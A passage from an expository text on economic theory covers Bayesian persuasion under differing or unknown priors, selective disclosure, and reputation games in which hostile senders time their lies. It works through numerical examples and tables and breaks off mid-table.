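| 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 17% |
| Just below 2/3 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 50% |

Mistrust helps the firm because it forces the leader to be clearer about bad news. A fully credible leader keeps "bad" vague so that the firm will go on making small investments, but a less credible leader has to give up that vagueness to make "good" believable. The judge gets no such benefit, because the prosecutor's best investigation already clears defendants only when they are certainly innocent, so the result unfavourable to the prosecutor has no vagueness to remove.

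Mistrust also stops helping the firm when it goes too far. Just below χ = 2/3, even a fully accurate report cannot raise the firm's belief to 3/4 after "good". The leader can no longer obtain a large investment, so the average drops abruptly from 4/3 to 1, and the firm's profit falls back to 1/4. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that a collapse of this kind occurs at some prior and some level of credibility unless a receiver who knew the truth would always do what the sender wants most. But collapses are rare at full credibility, so a sender who is almost certain to keep its promise usually does about as well as one who is bound by it. Economists have also tested in the laboratory how commitment affects what senders reveal.

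### When the receiver starts from a different prior

So far, the judge and the prosecutor have agreed that 30% of defendants are guilty. If the judge believes the share is different and the prosecutor knows it, the prosecutor will design the investigation around that belief. A formula in *Persuasion without Priors* (Parakhonyak and Sobolev, 2025) gives the results when 30% of defendants really are guilty.

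| Judge's prior probability of guilt | Innocent defendants implicated | Convictions | Wrongful convictions (share of all cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 9 | 38% | 8% |
| 20% | 1 in 4 | 48% | 18% |
| 30% (correct) | 3 in 7 | 60% | 30% |
| 40% | 2 in 3 | 77% | 47% |
| 50% | All | 100% | 70% |

The higher the judge's prior probability of guilt, the more the prosecutor can mislead. No guilty defendant goes free in any row, so the last column also gives the judge's total mistakes, and a judge who is too sceptical makes fewer of them than one whose prior is correct. Excessive suspicion did harm in the car market because sellers could offer only their word, whereas a prosecutor can respond to suspicion with more accurate evidence.

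Differing priors can also help a sender in ways that a two-state example cannot show. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) describe a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project. The project's benefit will be 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit the bureaucrat expects. The two know that they disagree about how likely each value is. The politician thinks the probabilities are 85%, 10% and 5%, for an average of 1.1, while the bureaucrat thinks they are 10%, 40% and 50%, for an average of 1.7.

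The politician can gain from a pilot study that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, the bureaucrat's effort falls from 1.7 to 1.5. If it isn't, the bureaucrat is left with 1 and 2, thinks 2 is five times as likely, and raises effort to 1.83. The politician thinks this second result is 90% likely, and so expects average effort of 1.8. If the study revealed the exact benefit, the politician would expect average effort of only 1.1. From the politician's point of view, the partial study will probably make the bureaucrat more overoptimistic, because the bureaucrat would raise effort after learning that the benefit is not 1.5, while the politician would then expect the benefit to be only about 1.06.

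Alonso and Câmara show that a sender who disagrees with the receiver can choose from the same sets of posteriors as one who agrees, but expects each posterior with a different probability than the receiver does. The sender can choose a test whose favourable results it considers more likely than the receiver does. When the receiver's action equals its expectation and there are at least three states, such a test exists for almost every pair of priors. By the sender's own estimate, disagreement therefore gives it more room to mislead. But if the bureaucrat, who is the receiver, has the correct prior, average effort will stay at 1.7 whatever study the politician orders.

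Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, identify conditions under which this advantage disappears. They prove that when there are two possible states and two people have different priors, each person expects more informative evidence to bring the other's belief closer, on average, to their own prior. Suppose Anne gives the good state a probability of 20% and Bob gives it 60%. If both will see the result of a test that is right 80% of the time in either state, Anne expects Bob's belief to average 46% afterwards. If the test is always right, she expects it to average 20%. Bob likewise expects the evidence to move Anne's belief, on average, towards his 60%.

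A sender like Anne, who wants Bob's belief to be high, would therefore rather show him nothing. With more states, she still can't gain from showing him evidence if his prior leans consistently toward higher states than hers, her payoff doesn't rise more than proportionally with his expectation, and every available test is ordered, meaning that better results always point toward higher states. The politician could gain because the test was unordered, with a favourable result that pointed to both the lowest and the highest benefit. A receiver who insisted on ordered tests would have prevented this.

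### When the sender does not know the receiver's prior

A sceptical judge gets better evidence only if the prosecutor allows for the scepticism, and prosecutors often have to gather evidence before they know who will hear the case. If the prosecutor designs the investigation for a judge who initially thinks the chance of guilt is 30%, but the case goes to one who thinks it is 20%, that judge will see an implicated defendant as only 37% likely to be guilty and will acquit everyone.

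Kosterina (2022), in *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, considers a sender who knows only the range of priors the receiver might hold and chooses the test with the best worst-case result. With two states, the worst case is the lowest prior in the range, so the sender designs the test for that receiver. Suppose the prosecutor knows only that the judge's prior is between 20% and 40%. The investigation then implicates one innocent defendant in four, and any judge in that range convicts everyone it implicates. A judge at 30% convicts wrongly in 18% of cases, compared with 30% if the prosecutor knew the prior, so hiding the prior reduces the prosecutor's power to mislead.

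With more than two states, no single prior is the worst for every test, and the sender hedges between priors. In one of Kosterina's examples, the state is 0, 1 or 2, and the receiver acts if its expectation is at least 1.6. The receiver gives state 2 a probability of one half and puts the other half entirely on 1 or entirely on 0, but the sender doesn't know which. To persuade both kinds of receiver with a single message recommending action, the sender can send it always in state 2, but at most two thirds of the time in state 1 and a quarter of the time in state 0.

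This hedging can hurt the people the receiver is judging. When guilt comes in degrees and the prosecutor knows that the judge shares its prior, the prosecutor's best investigation implicates everyone above some degree of guilt and no one below it. A prosecutor who doesn't know the judge's prior may implicate fewer moderately guilty people but some completely innocent ones. Kosterina finds that ignorance of the receiver's prior always hurts the sender, and that the receiver prefers an ignorant sender to one who knows its prior exactly. But making a partly ignorant sender more ignorant can leave the receiver better or worse off.

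Whether hiding the receiver's prior limits or widens the sender's power to mislead also depends on how the sender handles its uncertainty. In Parakhonyak and Sobolev's model, the sender minimizes regret, the gap between what it gets and what it would have got had it known the receiver's prior. A little uncertainty makes this sender more truthful, because passing slightly too many bad cases could lose the receiver altogether. With a lot of uncertainty, persuading the most sceptical receivers would mean giving up too much with everyone else. The sender then gambles on a more trusting receiver, and may pass more bad cases than it would if it knew the prior.

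### Extra tests that the receiver may never see

The prosecutor had to report everything the investigation found. Drug companies face a similar requirement for some trials, but they can run more trials after a drug is approved and may conceal or delay unfavourable findings. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender that publicly commits to one test and may then privately run others and show only the results it likes. The sender's type is its capacity, the number of extra tests it can run, and the receiver has a prior over that number.

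If the receiver knows exactly how many extra tests the sender can run, the sender loses nothing from its ability to hide results. For example, a sender who can run three extra tests runs three meaningless ones and shows the results, which proves that nothing is missing. A receiver who isn't sure of the number cannot rely on this proof, because the sender might have run a fourth test and hidden the result.

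Whether this doubt hurts the sender depends on what it would still like to prove after its best public test. In the paper's example, the receiver chooses action 0, 2 or 3, and the sender's payoff equals the action. The receiver must believe the state is good with probability at least 1/3 to choose 2 and at least 2/3 to choose 3. If the prior is 0.2, the sender's best public test leaves the receiver's belief at exactly 1/3 in 60% of cases and at 0 in the rest, for an average payoff of 1.2. But a sender who could run one more test after a belief of 1/3 would be tempted to find out the true state and show the result only if it was good, raising the action from 2 to 3. If the sender then showed nothing, the receiver's belief would drop below 1/3 and it would choose 0, because the sender would have revealed some of the good cases.

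Dai and colleagues give a formula for the most the sender can obtain in equilibrium when the sender can run at most one extra test.

| Receiver's probability that the sender can run no extra test | Sender's highest average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.20 |
| 10% | 1.14 |
| 33% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.05 |
| 90% | 1.17 |
| 100% | 1.20 |

For comparison, revealing the state every time would give the sender 0.6. The sender has more room to mislead when the receiver is confident about its capacity than when the receiver's prior is diffuse, even if the receiver is confident that the sender could be hiding something. More generally, Dai and colleagues prove that a sufficiently diffuse prior keeps the sender below its full persuasion payoff if, in some state, the sender would rather prove the truth than leave the receiver with any of the beliefs its best test can produce. When the prior is concentrated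 on one capacity, the sender can come close to that payoff.

These results assume that a receiver who sees proof of the state believes it. In a similar model by Arieli and Stewart, at least one equilibrium always gives the sender its full persuasion payoff, partly because their equilibrium concept lets the receiver disbelieve a proof it never expected to see.

Suspecting hidden tests does not protect the judge from the original prosecutor. The judge will already convict any defendant the investigation implicates, so the prosecutor gains nothing from further proof of guilt, and nothing can change the verdict on a defendant the investigation clears. The prosecutor can therefore obtain 60 convictions per 100 defendants whatever the judge believes about hidden tests.

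## Repeated messages and the timing of the first lie

So far, the receiver has made only one decision. A receiver who hears from the same sender repeatedly and can check each message afterwards also learns from the sender's record. A hostile sender can exploit this by telling the truth until more is at stake, then lying.

Ettinger and Jehiel (2020), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, give an example from the Second World War. German counter-intelligence took control of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network that reported to Moscow by radio. The Germans kept transmitting and at first included accurate and important information, presumably so that Moscow would still trust the network when a false report could do the most damage. The plan did not quite work, because the network's captured leader, Leopold Trepper, pretended to cooperate and got a warning to Moscow.

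### Friends and enemies

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a receiver who must decide whether to trust a sender whose motives are uncertain. The sender may be a friend, who shares the receiver's interests, or an enemy, who opposes them. An enemy can claim to be a friend as easily as a friend can, so a sender can build trust only by being reliable, for example by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information.

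An enemy in this position has to choose when to lie. Lying brings an immediate gain but ends the receiver's trust once the lie is discovered, while telling the truth helps the receiver and preserves that trust for later. The enemy should therefore lie once the immediate gain exceeds what it could still gain later by keeping that trust. This happens when the current decision is important compared with the ones still to come, or when few decisions remain.

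The prior affects how long an opponent behaves well. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) adapts an example from David Kreps and Robert Wilson. A board fills the same post five times in a row. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board each time. A more capable candidate is worth 1 when following the board's preferred policy and 0 otherwise. The capable candidate may share the board's aims or oppose them. An opponent gains 1 per period by following their own policy and 2 by holding the post.

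A board that thinks there is a one in three chance that the capable candidate shares its aims would not hire this candidate if there were only one period. But over five periods, there is an equilibrium in which the board hires the capable candidate for the first four. If the candidate is an opponent, it follows the board's policy for three periods, does so with probability one half in the fourth, and abandons it in the fifth. By the same formulas, a prior of 10% guarantees good behaviour only in the first period, while a prior of 60% guarantees it in the first four. The board benefits from this imitation. With a prior of one third, its expected total over the five periods is 4.17, compared with 2.5 from always hiring the safe candidate.

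Every period matters equally in that example, so good behaviour breaks down near the end. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, let one of the parties choose the stakes. In their model the receiver has the hidden bias, as when a retailer takes a manufacturer's advice on prices but does not share the manufacturer's aims. The manufacturer gives honest advice as long as the retailer has always acted as an unbiased one would. If the possible bias is large and the retailer's initial reputation is poor, both sides do best by starting with small decisions and moving on to larger ones, so that a biased retailer always has something to lose by acting on its bias. The larger the possible bias, the smaller the first decisions should be and the faster they should grow. Rising stakes encourage good behaviour early on, but they also make a later betrayal more harmful.

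### A game with one decisive period

Ettinger and Jehiel's game, which resembles Sobel's, illustrates these incentives numerically. A share α of senders are honest, and the rest are hostile. In each of the game's twenty periods, the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The sender sees the state and reports 0 or 1, and the receiver chooses any number between 0 and 1 and then learns the true state. The receiver loses the squared distance between its choice and the state, multiplied by the period's weight, and a hostile sender gains the same amount. The weight is δ in the fifth period and 1 in all others.

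The receiver's best choice is a number whose distance from the message, d, equals the probability that the message is false. In an ordinary period, a hostile sender earns d² by telling the truth and (1 − d)² by lying. Honest senders never lie, so the first lie proves that the sender is hostile. From then on, the sender lies at random half the time, and the receiver ignores the messages and chooses 1/2. The sender then earns a quarter of each period's weight.

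Ettinger and Jehiel prove that this game has only one equilibrium. The table shows it for α = 1/5 and δ = 5, assuming that the sender has not yet lied. The middle column follows from Bayes' rule.

| Period | Chance that a hostile sender lies | Probability that the sender is honest, before the message | Probability that the message is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 20% | 39% |
| 2 | 46% | 33% | 31% |
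| 3 | 39% | 47% | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | 59% | 8% |
| 5 | 100% | 65% | 35% |
| 6 onwards | None remain | 100% | 0% |

The *deceptive tactic* is to tell the truth until the high-stakes period and then lie. A hostile sender has a 0.52 × 0.54 × 0.61 × 0.80 probability of not lying in the first four periods, so it uses the deceptive tactic about 14% of the time.

Hostile senders can spread their first lies over the first five periods because they earn the same whichever one they pick. A sender who has told the truth three times, for example, can lie in period 4 or wait until period 5:

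- Lying in period 4 earns (1 − 0.083)² + 5/4, or about 2.09.
- Waiting earns 0.083² + 5 × (1 − 0.354)², which is also about 2.09.

If more hostile senders waited until period 5 to lie, receivers would trust the early messages more and the fifth message less, so hostile senders would gain more by lying early. If fewer waited, hostile senders would gain more by lying in period 5. The fifteen periods after the decisive fifth period don't affect how many wait, because every hostile sender has lied by the end of period 5.

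The receiver's trust in the sender's messages should therefore fall suddenly in period 5, even though the receiver is still growing more confident that the sender is honest. Of the first five messages, the fourth is the least likely to be false, because few hostile senders would reveal themselves by lying just before the decision that matters most. The fifth message is more than four times as likely to be false as the fourth.

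### Why few hostile senders can wait

Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, an earlier version of the same study, point out a limit on how often hostile senders can use the deceptive tactic. Suppose that a share w of them reach period 5 without lying and then all lie. The senders with clean records at that point consist of the honest ones, who make up α of all senders, and these hostile ones, who make up (1 − α) × w. If the hostile ones were more numerous, the fifth message would be false more often than true. The receiver would lean towards the opposite of the message, and a hostile sender would do better by telling the truth. In equilibrium, then,

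(1 − α) × w ≤ α, and therefore w ≤ α ÷ (1 − α)

The actual probability is well below this limit in each of the cases they study.

| α | δ | Hostile senders who use the deceptive tactic | Limit, α ÷ (1 − α) | Chance that the fourth message is false | Chance that the fifth message is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 5 | 7.5% | 11% | 24% | 40% |
| 1/5 | 5 | 14% | 25% | 8% | 35% |
| 1/5 | 10 | 18% | 25% | 6% | 42% |

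The share of hostile senders who wait until the fifth period to lie stays below the limit because telling the truth four times lowers their payoff, and the fifth period has to make up for that loss. At the limit, the fifth message would be equally likely to be true or false, so the receiver would ignore it. A lie would then gain the sender no more than if the receiver already knew the sender was hostile. When δ is very large, even a slight advantage in period 5 can make up for the loss from waiting, so the share who wait approaches the limit.

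Doubling δ from 5 to 10 makes the fifth message less trustworthy but the fourth slightly more trustworthy. A receiver who knows that a decision is unusually important to a hostile sender should discount the message more heavily for that reason alone.

The argument for the limit assumes that every hostile sender with a clean record lies in period 5. This holds in all three cases in the table but fails when honest senders are extremely rare. As α approaches zero, hostile senders lie about half the time in every period, so about one in 32 of them tells four truths and then a lie by chance. That share exceeds α ÷ (1 − α).

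### When waiting pays every hostile sender

With a more trusting receiver, every hostile sender may use the deceptive tactic. Suppose they all do, and the receiver knows it. The receiver then believes the first four messages completely, so telling the truth in those periods earns a hostile sender nothing. In period 5 the receiver expects a lie with probability 1 − α, and a lie earns

δ × (1 − (1 − α))² = α²δ

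A hostile sender who lied in period 1 instead would find the receiver fully trusting and earn 1. The receiver would then ignore it, so periods 2 to 5 would earn it a quarter of their combined weight, for a total of

1 + (3 + δ) ÷ 4

With α = 1/5 and δ = 5, waiting earns 0.2 and lying at once earns 3, so universal waiting cannot be an equilibrium. But the payoff from waiting, α²δ, rises quickly with α. For δ = 5, waiting is at least as good when 5α² ≥ 3, or when α is at least about 0.775. We calculated this threshold from the two payoffs that Ettinger and Jehiel give. It falls to about 0.65 when δ = 10, and it never falls below one half, however large δ becomes.

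The same comparison shows how the prior and the stakes together determine how long every hostile sender will tell the truth. If n ordinary periods come before the decisive one, then they all wait as long as

n ≤ δ × (4α² − 1) − 3

| Share of honest senders (α) | Longest wait when δ = 5 | Longest wait when δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | None | 1 period |
| 0.7 | 1 period | 6 periods |
| 0.8 | 4 periods | 12 periods |
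| 0.9 | 8 periods | 19 periods |

If the decisive period comes after more ordinary periods than this, at least some hostile senders will lie before it. A long run of true messages is therefore less reassuring when the receiver trusted the sender from the start and knows that a big decision is coming, because a hostile sender would also produce such a run under those conditions.

A higher prior of honesty gives each hostile sender more room to mislead but reduces expected harm, as it did above the trust threshold in the car market. The next table compares the two effects over the first five periods for δ = 5, assuming the receiver's prior is correct. It uses the hostile sender's payoff to measure room to mislead, and the receiver's average loss, rather than the number of mistaken decisions, to measure expected harm.

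| α | Hostile sender's payoff | Receiver's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1/10 | 2.31 | 2.21 |
| 1/5 | 2.38 | 2.09 |
| 0.8 | 3.20 | 0.80 |

When α is 0.2, a hostile sender earns only about 6% more than it would if the receiver knew its type. When α is 0.8, it earns 42% more, but the receiver loses much less overall because it meets a hostile sender only one time in five.

### Honest mistakes as cover

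In Ettinger and Jehiel's game, a single false message proves that the sender is hostile. But many real sources, such as financial commentators, are sometimes wrong without lying. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to senders with imperfect private information, such as company insiders and market "gurus", who can move prices with misleading announcements. Because honest sources also make mistakes, the public cannot be sure that a false announcement was a lie. They show that an opportunist can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding out.

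Honest mistakes can make lies harder to detect. Suppose a commentator's private information is right 80% of the time. An honest commentator reports it faithfully and so is wrong 20% of the time. An opportunist reports the opposite in a quarter of announcements and so is wrong 35% of the time (0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 80%). An investor who starts out 50% sure that the commentator is honest should lower that to 36% after a false announcement. Three correct announcements in a row would then raise it to 52%.

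The investor can still learn from a long record, but only slowly. Each announcement by the opportunist lowers the odds of honesty by about 6% on average, so roughly eleven announcements halve them. This calculation assumes that the opportunist lies at a fixed rate. An opportunist who lied only in the announcements that mattered most, and lied less after a run of honest errors, would be harder to detect.

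Mistakes also change the opportunist's incentives. In the game without mistakes, a hostile sender can exploit the receiver's trust only once, so it has to choose the moment carefully. When honest sources sometimes err, a lie uses up only part of that trust, and the sender can rebuild it and lie again. Benabou and Laroque conclude that when the public cannot easily verify whether announcements are truthful, insiders' trading may need to be restricted to preserve the integrity of prices. Such restrictions reduce what an insider can gain by lying, so they can help even if the public never learns which insiders are honest.

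### What a clean record proves

A record of true messages is evidence of honesty only to the extent that a hostile sender would have been less likely than an honest one to produce it. In the twenty-period game, a receiver who sees four true messages can reach very different conclusions, depending on when the receiver expects hostile senders to lie. The table uses a prior of 20% that the sender is honest.

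| How the receiver believes hostile senders behave | Probability of honesty after four true messages | Probability that the fifth message is false |
|---|---|---|
| They lie at random half the time | 80% | 10% |
| They follow the equilibrium for δ = 5 | 65% | 35% |
| They always wait for period 5 | 20% | 80% |

A receiver in the first row makes the same mistake as the second player in the two-round Up and Down game, who assumed that strategic opponents behave alike in every round. Ettinger and Jehiel think many of their laboratory subjects reasoned this way. To avoid the mistake, the receiver needs to know how often senders who have told the truth so far lie when the stakes rise. Knowing how often hostile senders lie overall is not enough, because a sender can lie in exactly half of the twenty periods and still tell the truth in the first four.

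In the last row, hostile senders pool with honest ones, so the receiver's prior stays the same no matter how many true messages it has seen. At α = 0.8 and δ = 5, where universal waiting is the equilibrium, a receiver that has seen four accurate reports should still see a 20% chance that the fifth is false.

In either equilibrium, telling the truth in period 5 would prove the sender is honest, because every hostile sender with a clean record lies then. But the receiver learns whether the fifth message was true only after acting on it. If honest senders sometimes made mistakes, this test would be inconclusive, because a hostile sender's lie might look like an honest error.

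## Long relationships and the logarithm of the prior

The hostile senders in the twenty-period game planned around one decisive period. Many relationships have no such period and no known end. For example, a firm serves new customers every week, and each can look up how it treated earlier ones. In such relationships, the size of the receiver's prior matters much less than whether it is above zero. An agent can win trust by imitating a commitment type that the receiver initially considered very unlikely. The maximum time this can take is about twice as long if the receiver initially gave that type a probability of 1 in 10,000 as it is if the probability was 1 in 100.

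### A firm and its customers

Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, explain the theory with a "product-choice game". In each period, a firm chooses high or low effort, and a new customer chooses a customized or standardized product before seeing the effort.

| | Customized product | Standardized product |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | Firm 2, customer 3 | Firm 0, customer 2 |
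| Low effort | Firm 3, customer 0 | Firm 1, customer 1 |

Low effort always gives the firm a payoff 1 higher than high effort does. If the game is played once, the firm therefore chooses low effort, the customer expects this and buys the standardized product, and each gets a payoff of 1. Both would do better if the firm could commit to high effort, because the customer would then buy the customized product, which customers prefer whenever high effort is more likely than not.

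Repetition makes the better outcome possible but does not guarantee it. If customers are sure that the firm is an opportunist, a patient firm's average payoff could be anything from 1 to 2, depending on the equilibrium. In the worst equilibrium, customers expect low effort no matter how often the firm has worked hard.

Suppose customers think there is a small chance that the firm is a commitment type that always works hard. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved that this chance rules out the bad equilibria for a patient firm. The firm values a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now, so a higher δ means a more patient firm. In every equilibrium, an opportunist's payoff is at least a bound that approaches 2 as δ approaches 1, where 2 is the payoff it could get by publicly committing itself in advance.

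The proof relies on an opportunist always being able to copy the commitment type. Whenever customers expect low effort and see high effort instead, their posterior probability that the firm is the commitment type jumps. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, these jumps cannot continue forever, and customers must eventually start to expect high effort.

That reasoning works when customers can see the firm's effort. If they see only imperfect signs of it, such as reviews, a hard-working firm will sometimes look lazy and its reputation will fall. Fudenberg and Levine covered this case in 1992 using more advanced probability theory. Gossner's *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation* (2011) gives a shorter argument that covers both cases.

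### Gossner's argument

The argument measures how badly customers predict what they are about to see. Let p(x) be the true probability of each possible signal x, and q(x) the probability that customers give it. The *relative entropy* of the prediction is

d(p‖q) = the sum over all x of p(x) × log(p(x) ÷ q(x))

with natural logarithms. It is zero if the prediction is exactly right and positive otherwise. If something is certain to happen and customers give it a probability of 50%, the error is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If they give it 1%, the error is about 4.6.

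Suppose the firm behaves exactly like the commitment type, to which customers gave prior probability μ. Mailath and Samuelson present the proof in four steps.

1. **A grain of truth.** Customers' probability for any complete history of signals is μ times its true probability, plus something for the other types. It is therefore at least μ times the true probability. The ratio inside the logarithm can never exceed 1 ÷ μ, so the relative entropy for the whole history is at most −log μ, however long the history is.
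2. **The chain rule.** The error in predicting a whole history equals the sum of the expected errors in predicting each period from the ones before it.
3. **The total.** The expected one-period errors, added up over the entire relationship, therefore come to at most −log μ.
4. **From errors to payoffs.** A customer who buys the standardized product must think that high effort is no more likely than low effort. Since the firm is in fact working hard, that customer's prediction is off by at least some fixed amount. A limited total leaves room for only so many of these customers.

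None of these steps depends on which equilibrium the players are in or which other types customers consider possible. There can be many other types, some very strange, but only the probability of the imitated type affects the bound.

### How many mistakes

If customers see effort perfectly, each customer who thinks high effort is less likely than not uses up more than 0.69 of the total. A prior of 0.01 allows a total of 4.61, enough for at most 6 such customers. A prior of 0.0001 allows 9.21, enough for at most 13. Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly. When customers see high effort that they thought was less likely than not, the posterior probability of the commitment type more than doubles, and a probability of 0.01 can double only six times without exceeding 1.

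Noisy observation makes the process much slower. In Mailath and Samuelson's example, customers see a good signal two thirds of the time after high effort and one third of the time after low effort. A customer who thinks high and low effort are equally likely expects a good signal half the time. If effort is actually high, the true figure is two thirds, and the customer's error, measured as relative entropy, is only about 0.057. With a prior of 0.01, the expected number of periods with an error this large is therefore at most about 81.

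The count also depends on how sure the receiver needs to be before trusting the agent. A customer who stands to lose a lot from low effort might require a 90% or 99% chance of high effort. An estimate slightly below such a threshold is a small error.

| Prior of the imitated type | Most periods below 50%, effort visible | Most periods below 90%, effort visible | Most periods below 99%, effort visible | Most expected periods below 50%, noisy signals |
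|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 21 | 229 | 41 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 43 | 458 | 81 |
| 0.0001 | 13 | 87 | 916 | 163 |

The count rises only fourfold down a column, even though the prior falls a thousandfold. Raising the required confidence from 50% to 99% has a far larger effect. These figures are upper limits, so customers may come to trust the firm much sooner.

### What a patient agent gains

For an opportunist, the periods of distrust are the price of a reputation. In the product-choice game, a firm that works hard gets 2 from each customer who trusts it and 0 from each one who doesn't. Gossner's argument then guarantees it an average payoff of at least

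2 × (1 − (1 − δ) × (−log μ) ÷ e)

where e is the smallest error that a distrustful customer can make, 0.69 with visible effort and 0.057 with noisy signals.

| Discount factor δ | Prior μ | Guaranteed payoff, effort visible | Guaranteed payoff, noisy signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.87 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 1.73 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 1.99 | 1.84 |
| 0.999 | 0.0001 | 1.97 | 1.67 |

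A firm can always get 1 by slacking, so the guarantee adds nothing in the first two rows of the last column. A firm ten times as patient gets most of the commitment payoff even when signals are noisy and the prior is 1 in 10,000.

A firm can profit more from a reputation for working hard most of the time than from one for working hard every time. Customers would still buy the customized product from a type that works hard at random two thirds of the time. If they also give some weight to this type, a firm that imitates it would average 2⅓ instead of 2, because it could slack about a third of the time. But this type is harder to tell apart from one that customers should not trust. At a prior of 0.01, the limit on periods of distrust rises from 6 to about 81 with visible effort, and from about 81 to about 744 with noisy signals.

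Agents can also build a reputation for keeping their word. In *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022), a firm announces what it intends to do, and customers see this announcement and whether the firm did what it announced in the past. In one example, a trusted firm gains 1 from providing high quality when its costs are low and loses 1 when they are high, and each happens half the time. A reputation for honesty is worth 0.5 on average, because the firm can choose to promise high quality only when its costs are low, while a reputation for always providing high quality would be worth 0.

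If the firm always knows which of its promises it can keep, customers distrust it in only a bounded number of periods. If accidents sometimes force it to break its word, the expected number of distrustful periods has no limit, but for a patient firm their weighted share shrinks toward zero as accidents become rare. The guarantee holds only if each action is sometimes impossible, so that honest firms eventually have to announce every action. Otherwise honest firms might never promise high quality, and an opportunist that promised it could not pass for an honest firm. The guarantee can also fail if customers see every past promise and action, because the firm then has to both make the same promises as an honest firm and keep them.

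Independent evidence about the firm's type reduces the payoff that imitation can guarantee. Mailath and Samuelson, following work by Hu, add a signal in each period that is independent of the firm's effort and points to its true type with some fixed probability. If the signal is right 60% of the time, a very patient firm with visible effort is still guaranteed about 1.77. At 70% the guarantee falls to 1.02, and from about 78% it disappears. The guarantee survives weak signals because they never make customers certain of the firm's type. Customers who have nearly concluded that the firm is an opportunist, and so expect low effort, will still revise their view sharply if they see high effort.

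### What a limited number of mistakes can cost

The same mathematics also limits how often a sender can surprise the receiver. The first three steps hold even if the imitated type is dishonest or changes its behaviour from one period to the next. Suppose a sender's true strategy is to lie in every tenth message, or to tell the truth until period 100 and then lie. If the receiver gave that exact strategy a prior of 0.01 and can check each message afterwards, there are at most 6 periods in which the receiver gives less than even odds to what the sender actually does.

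But this limits the number of mistakes, not how much harm each one does. Suppose a receiver is 99% sure that a sender is honest and assigns the other 1% to the deceptive tactic, in which the sender lies in the fifth period. Four true messages leave the receiver 99% sure, and the fifth message is false. The error in that period is −log 0.01, which uses up the whole total. The receiver will never be wrong about this sender again, but the fifth decision may have mattered more than all the others combined.

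The firm's payoff guarantee avoids this problem because no single period contributes much to its total payoff when δ is close to 1. A receiver has the same protection only if the stakes are spread as evenly across periods, which they were not in the twenty-period game.

When the prior μ is zero, there is no limit, because −log μ grows without bound as μ approaches zero and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. Consider a receiver who thinks that every sender either always tells the truth or lies at random half the time. The actual sender lies in every second message. After the first lie, the receiver is certain that the sender lies at random, and from then on it gives every message a 50% chance of being true. It never learns the simple alternating pattern. With a prior of 1 in 10,000 on that pattern, the receiver would have made at most 13 of these coin-flip predictions.

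A positive prior doesn't help if the receiver's own choices prevent it from seeing evidence. In another of Mailath and Samuelson's examples, a customer first decides whether to buy, and the firm chooses its effort only after a sale. Both sides get 0 without a sale and 1 from a sale with high effort. A sale with low effort gives the firm 2 and the customer −1. If customers give the hard-working type a small prior and expect opportunists to choose low effort, none of them buys. The firm never gets to show effort, and its payoff is 0 however patient it is. Customers predict perfectly in this equilibrium, since they expect no sale and see none. Levine and Fudenberg note that their result needs modification when the two sides don't move at the same time, since different strategies may then look the same to the receiver. A related problem, which economists call bad reputation, can arise when honest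 agents try to avoid looking dishonest.

### Reputations that fade

An opportunist can build a reputation from noisy signals but cannot keep it forever. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that, under imperfect observation, no player can permanently sustain a reputation for behaviour that would not be an equilibrium if its type were known. In the noisy product-choice game, customers of an opportunistic firm eventually become almost certain that it is opportunistic.

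The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that customers' posterior for the hard-working type stayed above some positive level forever.

1. Customers would have to have stopped learning from the signals, which is possible only if they expected an opportunist to work just as hard as the commitment type.
2. They would then buy the customized product whatever the latest signals were.
3. The firm would eventually realize that a bad signal no longer cost it anything, and it would slack.
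4. Customers can follow this reasoning too, so they would not expect an opportunist to work hard after all.

This result depends on customers seeing only noisy signals of the firm's effort. If they can see the effort itself, there are equilibria in which an opportunist works hard in every period because a single lapse would expose it, so customers never learn its type. With noisy signals, customers might mistake a lapse for bad luck, so the firm is always tempted to slack a little, and over time the slacking shows up in its record.

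This result is compatible with the payoff guarantee because the two concern different parts of the relationship. In the example where good signals occur two thirds or one third of the time, a firm that customers know to be an opportunist slacks in every period and gets a payoff of 1. If customers give the hard-working type any positive prior probability, a sufficiently patient opportunist expects at least 1.75 at the outset. In some of these equilibria it is nearly certain to end up slacking in every period, but so late that this has little effect on the payoff it expects at the start. This matters more to customers who arrive late, and to an observer who comes across an old relationship without knowing its age and so cannot tell whether the firm is still building its reputation or has already lost it.

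### Imitating a partly honest type

A firm treats its customers well while it imitates a hard-working type. An agent can do more harm by imitating a type that lies sometimes, but not often enough to lose the receiver's trust. Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022) study how such an agent would behave in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*. One of their examples is a health agency that can warn the public about an infectious disease. The agency always wants people to take strict precautions, but people want to take them only when the risk is high.

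Suppose the risk is high in 25% of periods. A commitment type always warns when the risk is high and gives a false warning in 20% of low-risk periods. The public learns the true risk after each period. How often an opportunist can give false warnings and still be believed depends on its reputation for being the commitment type.

| Agency's reputation | Highest rate of false warnings (share of low-risk periods) |
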